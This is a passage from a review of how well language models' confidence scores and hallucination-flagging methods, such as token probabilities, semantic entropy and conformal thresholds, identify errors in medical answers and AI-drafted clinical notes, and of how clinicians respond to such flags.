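ECE is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and it counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. It therefore doesn't measure how often a model is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.10 if all its answers are right, and an ECE of 0 if one in ten is wrong.

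If a model is overconfident in every bin, an ECE of 0.10 means that at least one answer in ten is wrong, because the ECE then equals the model's average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't be larger than its error rate. It doesn't mean that the model gave those wrong answers with high confidence. For example, a model that states 60% confidence every time and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10.

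In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions and separately counted confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. In a second test, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the correct choice.

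| Model and test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary questions | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5, ordinary questions | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o, right option removed | 38.2% | 86.3% | 0.486 | 42.8% |
| GPT-5, right option removed | 19.2% | 69.1% | 0.600 | 18.6% |

GPT-4o on ordinary questions and GPT-5 on the altered ones made confident errors at nearly the same rate (18.0% and 18.6%), although their expected calibration errors (ECE) differed by a factor of five. Finding out how often a model is confidently wrong therefore requires counting those answers, because ECE doesn't give that rate.

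GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on ordinary questions. On the altered questions, it chose "insufficient information" less often than GPT-4o did, but its confidence dropped more than GPT-4o's. The test is somewhat unfair to both models because removing an answer option doesn't remove any information about the patient. "None of these" would therefore have been a more accurate choice than "insufficient information", and some models may have picked the closest remaining option for that reason.

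The researchers also added warnings to the ordinary questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly moved, and they treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the questions themselves had not changed, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should not have fallen much. The strongest warning did cut GPT-4o's confident errors from 18.0% to 13.0%.

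### Nearly the same score for right and wrong answers

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, examined discrimination, meaning whether models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They gave 12 models 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, each in three wordings, for 1,965 in total. The models had to divide 100% among the four answer options. Averaged over all the models, confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

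GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. The abstract describes this 5.4-point difference as the largest for any model, but the results table lists 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. GPT-4o's scores varied a lot, so its 5.4-point difference is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Assuming the scores are roughly bell-shaped, its AUC is about 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

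Weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B had an accuracy of 46% and an average confidence of about 76%. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% accuracy and 63% confidence, whereas in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues it was overconfident by 12 points. The two studies used different questions and also asked for confidence in different ways. One had the model divide 100% among four options, which forces it to take the alternatives into account, while the other asked only for a single score. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a hospital that changes the prompt has to measure calibration again.

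Patients' questions about their scans are closer to clinical use because they need answers in ordinary sentences. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, with and without details such as the patient's age, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers. Its grades matched the final verdicts of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200 answers, though the panel had read Gemini's reasons before settling disputed cases.

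Confidence barely correlated with quality. The highest correlation for any model was 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, and Grok gave 69% of its answers a 10. Of 146 answers with a clinically significant error, 129 (88%) had a confidence of 8 or more.

That 88% is less alarming than it seems, because nearly all the good answers had scores that high too. Claude was the exception. The published rates imply that only about 3% of its answers scored below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. A low score from Claude was therefore a useful warning, though a high score offered little reassurance because the other 16 serious errors scored 8 or higher. A correlation computed over thousands of answers, nearly all scored 8 or higher, would barely reflect this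 pattern. The numbers are small, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

Models' confidence scores can be almost constant when they assess medical images. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 90 for 99.4% of the images. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each reported nearly the same confidence in their leading diagnosis from case to case, including cases that dermatologists found difficult. When Gemini 3 Flash gave a diagnosis a confidence of five out of five, at least one of three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time. The study advises against using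 such scores to decide which cases a doctor needs to see.

Training is probably part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but that later training to follow instructions and please users worsens their calibration even as accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

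Some recent models are much better calibrated on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines the confidence scale for each model, with 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103), and its stated confidence closely tracked its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence had almost no relationship to its accuracy. The questions were not medical, so these results show only that good calibration is possible.

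Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through developers' technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. In medical research, only a minority of studies report calibration, according to the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare*.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. When the answer is a single letter, as on a multiple-choice question, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence score, so there is no need to ask the model for one.

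*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Token probability had the higher AUC in every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

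With GPT-4o, which had the highest AUC on both signals, a reviewer would find more errors by checking fewer answers if they used token probability instead of stated confidence. The researchers chose the threshold for each signal that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-4o gets about 110 wrong. A reviewer who checked every answer below the threshold for stated confidence would read about 384 answers and find 81 of the errors. With token probability, the reviewer would read 283 answers and find 96. Both results are slightly optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same questions.

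Token probabilities ranked the answers better, but they were still too high for most models. For GPT-4o, the two signals had almost the same Brier score (0.09 and 0.10), so the advantage was mainly in separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Token probabilities can't always be used to measure confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide token probabilities at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5. The probabilities can also be misleading when a model reasons at length before answering. By the time the model writes "C", its reasoning may already state that the answer is C, which makes the letter's probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

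In free text, the decision is spread across many tokens. A scribe could write "call if breathless", "ring if short of breath" or "return if breathing worsens", and the probability of each wording would be low even if the model gave the same advice every time. Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens therefore mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing.

### Asking the same question many times

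Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as a confidence score. If 12 of 15 answers give pneumonia as the diagnosis, the confidence score is 80%.

In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues tested this on open-ended questions, with physicians marking the answers. They used exam questions with the answer options removed, published case reports and cases of their own. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models answered each question 15 times. Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so the researchers measured agreement by having GPT-4 count how many answers meant the same as the most common one, and by comparing the answers' embeddings, the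 numerical representations of meaning that BERTScore also uses.

Agreement generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or token probability. Measuring agreement with embeddings gave the highest AUCs, from 0.68 to 0.79, but the similarity scores were poorly calibrated because nearly all of them were between 0.8 and 1.0. GPT-4's counts had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.74 and came much closer to the true accuracy. For diagnosis, however, stated confidence was the best signal for Llama 3. Nearly every signal worked less well for questions about treatment than for diagnosis. Savage and colleagues suggest this may be because several treatments are often partly right.

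Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases, with 20 runs per case. They calculated three scores from the runs:

- the share of runs that chose the most common answer;
- an entropy score, which also takes account of how the other runs were spread;
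- a weighted score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence.

If 12 of 20 runs give A and 8 give B, A's share is 60% and the entropy score is 0.58. If the other 8 runs are split evenly between B and C, A's share is still 60%, but the entropy score drops to 0.41. If the 12 runs that give A have an average stated confidence of 80%, the weighted score is 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

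| AUC | First stated confidence | Share of runs | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement helped greatly with Gemini, made little difference with GPT-5, and was no better than a single stated confidence with Claude. There were only 94 cases, so only the difference for Gemini is large enough to take seriously.

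Han and colleagues favour the weighted score, which also gave the lowest ECE for three of the four models. For GPT-5, the ECE was 0.098, compared with 0.176 for the first stated confidence. Some of that improvement arises because multiplying two percentages gives a smaller one, and almost any formula that lowers an overconfident model's scores will improve its calibration. The researchers devised the score after collecting the data and say it needs testing on other cases.

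Repeated sampling is slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds to answer a case once and nearly half an hour to answer it 20 times. The researchers found that about ten runs were enough, but ten runs still took about 16 minutes. A clinician with a patient in the room can't wait that long, although a hospital auditing old records could.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy extends repeated sampling to free text by grouping answers according to meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

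1. The software runs the same prompt several times.
2. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software divides the size of each group by the number of answers, which gives the group's share, p.
4. It calculates the entropy of the shares, −Σ p × log(p).

Suppose we give a model the transcript of the telephone call ten times and ask each time for the most likely diagnosis. Six answers mean acute bronchitis, three mean pneumonia and one means a cold. The entropy is 0.90, using natural logarithms. *HalluScan* divides this by the highest possible value, log(10) for ten answers, to get 0.39. If all ten answers meant acute bronchitis, the result would be 0, even if each was worded differently.

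*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared semantic entropy with other signals in ten open-weight models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The models wrote long answers but also had to choose one of four options, so the researchers could group the answers by option without an entailment model. Semantic entropy performed best overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, on questions from six common specialties, it had an AUC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05. Average token probability had an AUC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.17, which is consistent with token probability depending partly on how an answer is phrased.

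Confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, than for any of the larger models, though it was among the least accurate and worst calibrated. A weak model can be easier to check than a strong one if its answers are scattered when it is wrong, while the strong model's errors look like its right answers.

Testoni and Calixto also tested a signal that needs less computation because it takes only one run, using two models that write out their reasoning. They counted the words and word fragments in the reasoning, the questions it contained and the number of times "Wait" appeared, then trained a simple formula to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. The AUC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for the other model, lower than for semantic entropy but higher than for token probability. Training the formula takes a few hundred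 answers already marked right or wrong, and nobody has tested it on clinical text.

### Why a consistent error defeats resampling

These sampling methods measure whether a model gives the same answer again. This works well for detecting errors that arise partly by chance, such as an invented date that changes with every run, but it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned that notes about a cough usually include "chest clear", all ten drafts of the telephone note may report an examination. Agreement is then 100% and semantic entropy is 0, the same as for the three days of cough that the patient did report. A mistake in the transcript has the same effect, since every draft will copy it.

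In the ultrasound study, GPT-4o's answers agreed with one another almost as often as Gemini 3 Pro's (both had a kappa of nearly 0.8), but GPT-4o's most common answer was right in only 47% of cases, compared with 72% for Gemini. GPT-4o mostly repeated its errors, so its agreement score was little use for telling wrong answers from right ones. Taking the majority answer from 20 runs didn't help Gemini either, and its accuracy slipped from 74% to 72%.

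Overconfidence is worse on questions that invite a habitual answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions designed to catch models that follow a familiar pattern when the case calls for something else. Models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were often wrong, but their repeated answers to the same question agreed enough to produce high confidence scores.

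Outside medicine, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) took the questions on which models had hallucinated in seven datasets and counted how often every sampled answer had the same meaning. In those cases, semantic entropy is 0 and cannot flag the error. The share was 39% for a set of ambiguous questions and 99% for summaries of financial documents. The result for summaries is the most worrying for clinical use, because an AI scribe also works from a fixed source, which leaves less room for its drafts to differ. Token probabilities helped detect some of these repeated hallucinations, but on most of the datasets, 21% to 56% of them had less token uncertainty than the typical sound answer.

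*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which it credits to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), as a way to detect a subset of hallucinations. Sampling from several models would catch some of the rest, but not errors the models share.

### From exam questions to notes and summaries

Models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale on exam questions, and this is the exam finding most likely to hold in other settings. The same clustering appears in free-text answers about radiology reports and, for two of the three models tested, in readings of children's wrist X-rays. Better prompts have not reliably fixed it. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested fairly small models on questions about medical images and found no prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration, though confidence based on repeated sampling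 was better calibrated than stated confidence.

Calibration seems to be harder on real records than on exam questions. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise an uncertain diagnosis in real hospital notes. The best model without special training was 5.7% accurate. Models trained for the task reached 59% to 66%, so training can improve this ability, at least for notes like those in the training data.

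ECE values measured on exam questions do not carry over to clinical notes. An exam question has one answer that is right or wrong, but a note has dozens of claims, so a single score for a note is ambiguous. Hallucinations appear in 1.47% of sentences but perhaps 36% of notes, so a model could state either 98.5% or 64% confidence and be well calibrated, depending on whether the reader takes the number to describe a sentence or the whole note.

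Scoring each claim separately removes that ambiguity but makes good calibration too easy to achieve. A model that gave 98.5% confidence to every sentence of such notes would have an ECE close to 0 but would not identify any errors. Discrimination is therefore the more useful measure for notes and summaries, but few studies have measured it claim by claim. The radiology study by Shin and colleagues comes closest because its answers had to fit a written report, but it collected only one score per answer.

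Anyone asking a model to score a claim must also specify whether the score is for the claim being true or for the transcript supporting it. The patient with the cough probably did have a clear chest, as most people with a mild cough do. A model asked how likely "chest clear" is to be true could reasonably give it 90%, although the transcript contains no examination. Exam questions don't raise this problem, because they test only correctness. A scribe model would have to be asked whether the transcript supports the claim, which means checking its own note. The missing penicillin allergy would still get no score, because the note contains no claim about it.

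Agreement between drafts is also harder to interpret in notes. Two different exam answers can't both be right, but two drafts of a note can differ because one leaves out something true. If only six of ten drafts include the advice to call if breathless, the advice looks doubtful even though the clinician gave it. If all ten include the invented chest examination, it looks certain. A developer could reduce the problem by counting only the drafts that contradict a claim, but the invented examination would still pass, because a draft that omits it doesn't contradict it.

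## Can flags be given a known miss rate, and do they help reviewers?

The number of errors a check misses depends on its threshold. Developers often keep a default threshold or choose the one that did best on a test set, but a hospital can't tell from either choice how many errors the flags will miss. With a statistical method called conformal risk control, the hospital sets the highest miss rate it will accept, and the method finds the threshold that meets it with the fewest flags. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind applied this method to medical summaries.

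### Choosing the threshold

The method needs a set of documents with the errors already marked. For CARE, GPT-5 compared summaries with their sources and labelled each summary sentence as supported or unsupported. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then rated each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software averaged the ratings. Once the threshold is set, only the cheaper model has to check new summaries.

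Suppose GPT-5-mini scores the telephone note. It rates "chest clear" unsupported four times and partly supported once, for an average score of 0.1. It rates "acute bronchitis" supported twice and partly supported three times, for an average of 0.7. The software flags any sentence that scores at or below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the invented examination, while 0.7 flags the diagnosis too.

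To choose between such thresholds, the software tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each value, it counts the labelled documents with a miss, meaning at least one hallucinated sentence that gets no flag. It keeps the lowest threshold that satisfies this rule:

(documents with a miss + 1) / (labelled documents + 1) ≤ target

With 350 labelled documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 may contain a miss, because 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%.

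The added 1 stands for the next document, which nobody has labelled. If that document comes from the same population as the other 350, it is equally likely to be any one of the 351, so its chance of containing a miss is roughly the share of misses among all of them. The rule counts the unlabelled document as a miss. This hardly changes the result with 350 labelled documents, but with five and no misses among them, the result is 1/6, or 16.7%, which is too high for a 15% target.

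A poor judge can meet the same target, but it has to flag more sentences. When the researchers used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, the software met the target by flagging every sentence of every summary.

The target also applies to all documents, including those without hallucinations. If only 30% of a clinic's notes contain a hallucination, a 15% target allows the flags to miss something in half of the notes that contain one. A hospital should also ask for the miss rate among documents that contain a hallucination.

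Developers can use the same method to limit false alarms instead. *RadFlag* (2024), a detector for AI-written radiology reports, compares each sentence with other reports the model generated and flags sentences that those reports rarely support. Its threshold caps the share of correct sentences that it flags. This reduces the time radiologists spend on false alarms but doesn't limit missed hallucinations, so a buyer offered a detector with a "guarantee" needs to know which error it limits.

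### Results on five tasks

Bedi and colleagues tested *CARE* on summaries that a Llama model wrote for five tasks. For each collection, they repeatedly chose the thresholds on a random 70% of the documents and tested them on the rest. The target was always 15%.

| Task | Documents with a missed hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Labelled hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes from conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% |
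| Hospital courses | 12.5% | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| Radiology impressions | 5.7% | 24.4% | 82.9% |
| Discharge summaries | 12.8% | 22.6% | 94.9% |
| Abstracts of research articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 86.2% |

The average miss rate stayed below the target on every task. Many flags were false, as expected when errors are rare. The published rates imply that about 22% to 49% of the flagged sentences, depending on the task, were ones GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinations. In one visit note, about a man with heart failure, the software flagged 6 of 33 sentences. Two were unsupported, including an instruction to monitor his blood pressure. The other four, such as a plan to arrange a follow-up appointment, were supported by the conversation, according to GPT-5.

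The researchers also ran GPT-5-mini, an entailment model and AlignScore at the usual default threshold of 0.5. In 5 of 7 combinations of detector and task, miss rates modestly exceeded the 15% limit, at between 15.8% and 19.6%, though the detectors weren't designed to meet it. A small increase in flagging could correct this. On visit notes, flagging 13.7% of sentences instead of 11.7% cut GPT-5-mini's miss rate from 18.3% to 12.2%. The default can also flag too much. On radiology impressions, the entailment model met the target but flagged 58% of sentences, which the calibrated threshold cut to 40%. Without labelled documents, a hospital cannot tell whether a default threshold flags too few sentences or too many.

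The number of flags also depends on which model writes the summaries. For visit notes by GPT-5, the software had to flag 62% of the sentences to meet the target, compared with 14% for notes by Llama. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the newer models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported. A hospital that switched to a stronger scribe could therefore get several times as many flags.

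Two clinicians independently marked hallucinations in 46 of the documents, and the software had flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked (88%). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the 83 counts a sentence twice if both clinicians marked it (there were only 53 different sentences), and most of the documents came from the set used to choose the thresholds. On visit notes, the flags missed a hallucination in 3 of 15 documents by one clinician's marks and in 4 of 15 by the other's. Both rates exceed 15%, but 15 documents are too few to show that the true rate does.

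### The cost of catching omissions

To find omissions, the software scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to leave it out, then shows the reviewer the sentences that pass both thresholds. The target is different here because a long record can contain dozens of omissions. The software should miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average, so missing 1 of 20 counts as 5% rather than as a complete failure.

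The two thresholds have to be chosen together. A developer might first set the importance threshold to meet the target, then add a filter that removes sentences the summary already seems to cover. The filter will sometimes remove a real omission, and the importance threshold was set without counting these misses. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the task.

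*CARE* instead tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most text. It stops at the first pair for which the evidence is too weak, then uses the earlier pair that shows the reviewer the least text. This gives 95% confidence that the average share of missed omissions is within the target, but requires at least 19 labelled documents. If 15% of documents contained a miss, 18 in a row without one would happen by chance 5.4% of the time (0.85^18), and 19 in a row would happen 4.6% of the time, just below the 5% that the method allows.

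The amount of reading was tolerable for short sources. Reviewers would have to read 29% of the source sentences for visit notes and 26% for radiology impressions. For the three tasks with long sources, they would have to read between 62% and 72%. The discharge records averaged about 359 sentences, and the software would show 236 of them, so a clinician might as well read the whole record. Even with that many sentences shown, at least one omission would remain hidden in 94% of those documents, because the target limits the share of omissions missed and not the chance of missing any.

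Part of the problem is how the labels define importance. In the 16 hospital records that the clinicians checked, GPT-5 labelled an average of 36 source sentences as important, while the summaries averaged 14 sentences. A good summary can merge several facts into one sentence, but with such a long list, many omissions are inevitable. By this standard, the summaries left out nearly half of the important sentences. A list restricted to critical facts, like the one in Composo's pipeline, would give reviewers less to read, but only by leaving out everything judged less than critical.

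### What the guarantee leaves out

A miss rate of 15% is an average over all documents, so it doesn't give the rate for a particular patient or group. Suppose one patient in ten speaks through an interpreter. The flags could miss a hallucination in 60% of those patients' notes and in 10% of everyone else's, and the overall rate would still be 15%. In the tests on visit notes, the software missed 5.7% of a document's omissions on average, but at least half in the worst 5% of documents.

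For hallucinations, the guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of documents that a hospital might label. An unlucky set can produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 15%, and the hospital would have no way of knowing. The procedure for omissions is stricter because its 95% confidence applies to the specific threshold pair that the hospital uses.

Both guarantees assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones. When the researchers chose the hallucination threshold on the shorter discharge records and applied it to the longer ones, the miss rate rose to 17.5%, probably because longer summaries have more sentences that could contain an error. Omission thresholds transferred better. The researchers applied each task's thresholds to the other four tasks, and the average share of omissions missed stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 cases. They still recommend choosing new thresholds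 for each setting, since these results had no guarantee. Updating the scribe or the judge also changes the conditions, so a hospital would need a new set of labelled notes. Labelling 100 documents with models cost between $0.58 and $114 in fees, depending on their length.

The more serious limitation is that the labels came from a model, GPT-5, so the guarantee covers only errors that GPT-5 would detect. On visit notes, GPT-5 detected only about half of the hallucinations that clinicians marked. The flags still covered most of the clinicians' marks, because GPT-5-mini gave many of those sentences low scores. But of 19 hallucinations that GPT-5 missed in the visit notes, GPT-5-mini gave 7 a perfect score, and no threshold would catch those without flagging every sentence. The two models come from the same family, so they may miss the same errors. When the researchers simulated label errors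 concentrated on sentences that the judge had also accepted, the miss rate on discharge summaries rose to 27%.

Having clinicians write the labels would at least make the target a clinical one, but it would not settle what counts as an error. The two clinicians agreed on only 10 of 16 documents about whether the hospital course contained any hallucination.

### What reviewers did with the flags

A flag improves a note only if the reviewer responds to it correctly. Bedi and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with three clinicians who had all co-written *CARE*. Each reviewed 25 documents, randomly shown with or without flags. They highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

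| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% is the main result, but it counts an omission as found whenever the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions. If the clinicians had paid no attention to them and found 50.4% on their own, as they did without help, the two together would have covered about 78.5%, assuming that they overlapped no more than by chance:

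1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.567) = 0.785

The 79.0% is therefore about what we would expect if the clinicians had never looked at the flags. The second row is a better test of whether the flags changed what they did. The clinicians' own highlighting improved by 9.9 percentage points, with gains for all three clinicians, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The edited summaries show little sign that flags helped. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of them, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences when they had flags and 47% when they did not. But the flags do not seem to have directed their attention, because clinicians who had flags edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would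 limit any effect of flags on the edits.

The study is small, and its flags came from an earlier version of the software, so a better version might help more. It does show that flags need not increase review time. In a separate pilot, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports in an interface that placed charts beside the matching text. They found information easily, but review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything they were responsible for. A checker can save time only if the clinician will leave some sentences unchecked, which is safe only when the flags miss very little.

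### Too many false flags

Reviewers who see many false warnings may start to dismiss them all, a problem that hospitals call alert fatigue. The experiment with the three clinicians did not measure this, but the number of flags gives some idea of the risk. The software showed an average of 25 possible omissions per review, of which about 18% matched GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own highlights matched even less often (15%), and they highlighted about half of the flagged sentences. The experiment cannot show whether the labels were too narrow or the flags persuaded clinicians to highlight sentences that did not matter.

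The calibrated thresholds produce 3.7 hallucination flags per visit note. A clinician with 20 visits in a day would see 74 flags, about 53 of them false by the rates above. The clinician would also have about 300 source sentences to check for omissions.

A system can deal with false flags before a person sees them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes software that checks each claim in an answer against passages from European heart guidelines and corrects those it rejects. Only 45% to 51% of the rejected claims were true hallucinations. Even so, the first drafts contained 284 hallucinations, while only 32 final answers (1.7%) had a genuine error. Showing every rejection to a cardiologist would have wasted time on about half of them. Automatic correction avoids that burden, but it can alter claims that were already correct.

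### Text without a flag

Flags may also make people less careful with the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual phrases, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. The risk is greatest for repeated hallucinations that resampling misses. This warning is not an experimental result, but potential users of such tools share the concern. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes a tool that extracts data from endometriosis ultrasound reports and highlights the evidence for each item. Workshop participants named false reassurance as a main obstacle to adopting it, because the highlights could encourage users to skim critical fields and miss errors.

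Some clinicians change little even without flags. In the pilot by Taylor et al. (2026), 143 of 960 AI scribe notes (14.9%) went into the record unedited. Individual physicians changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the AI-generated words. Physicians also rated 356 of their own notes, and 94.7% of those had no significant errors, so leaving a note unedited doesn't prove carelessness. But a physician who already edits little could easily take an absence of flags as permission to sign.

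Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice show how strongly it can sway reviewers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

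| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. They were judging images and had no quality flags, so the percentages don't apply to notes. But an AI draft is also a suggestion, and when a wrong sentence has no flag, both the draft and the missing flag suggest to the reviewer that it is right.

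With CARE's thresholds, an interface could show clinicians a warning alongside those signals that about one visit note in eight still contains an unflagged hallucination, which was the miss rate in the tests. The reader experiment did not include such a warning, so its effect is unknown.

What a flag shows beside a doubtful sentence also affects how well reviewers catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the document, some also had passages retrieved from it, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. It is therefore probably better for a flag to show the passage from the transcript and let the clinician judge it.

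*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Software could find and highlight these inconsistencies. This would help with careless errors, but the software would not highlight a consistent explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

### How people read stated confidence

Readers may not know what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and found that they interpreted such scores in several incompatible ways. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot.) Some took "85%" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that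 the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

In the main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one answer about gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw a confidence label or percentage, sources, or sources plus cautious or confident wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

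Participants rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers were also rated 3.77 on average, and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence labels were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, but they affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and even low-confidence answers scored well above the middle of the scale. Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, with or without a confidence indicator. When they learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the answer had been shown with high confidence.

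People also overestimate models when they see no score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who had read the models' answers and explanations. The people's confidence was much less well calibrated, mainly because they thought the models were more accurate than they were. A model's internal confidence contains information that its ordinary prose does not convey, which is a good reason to look for ways to display it.

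The wording of an uncertainty message seems to matter. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Their own experiment tested whether more detailed information helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

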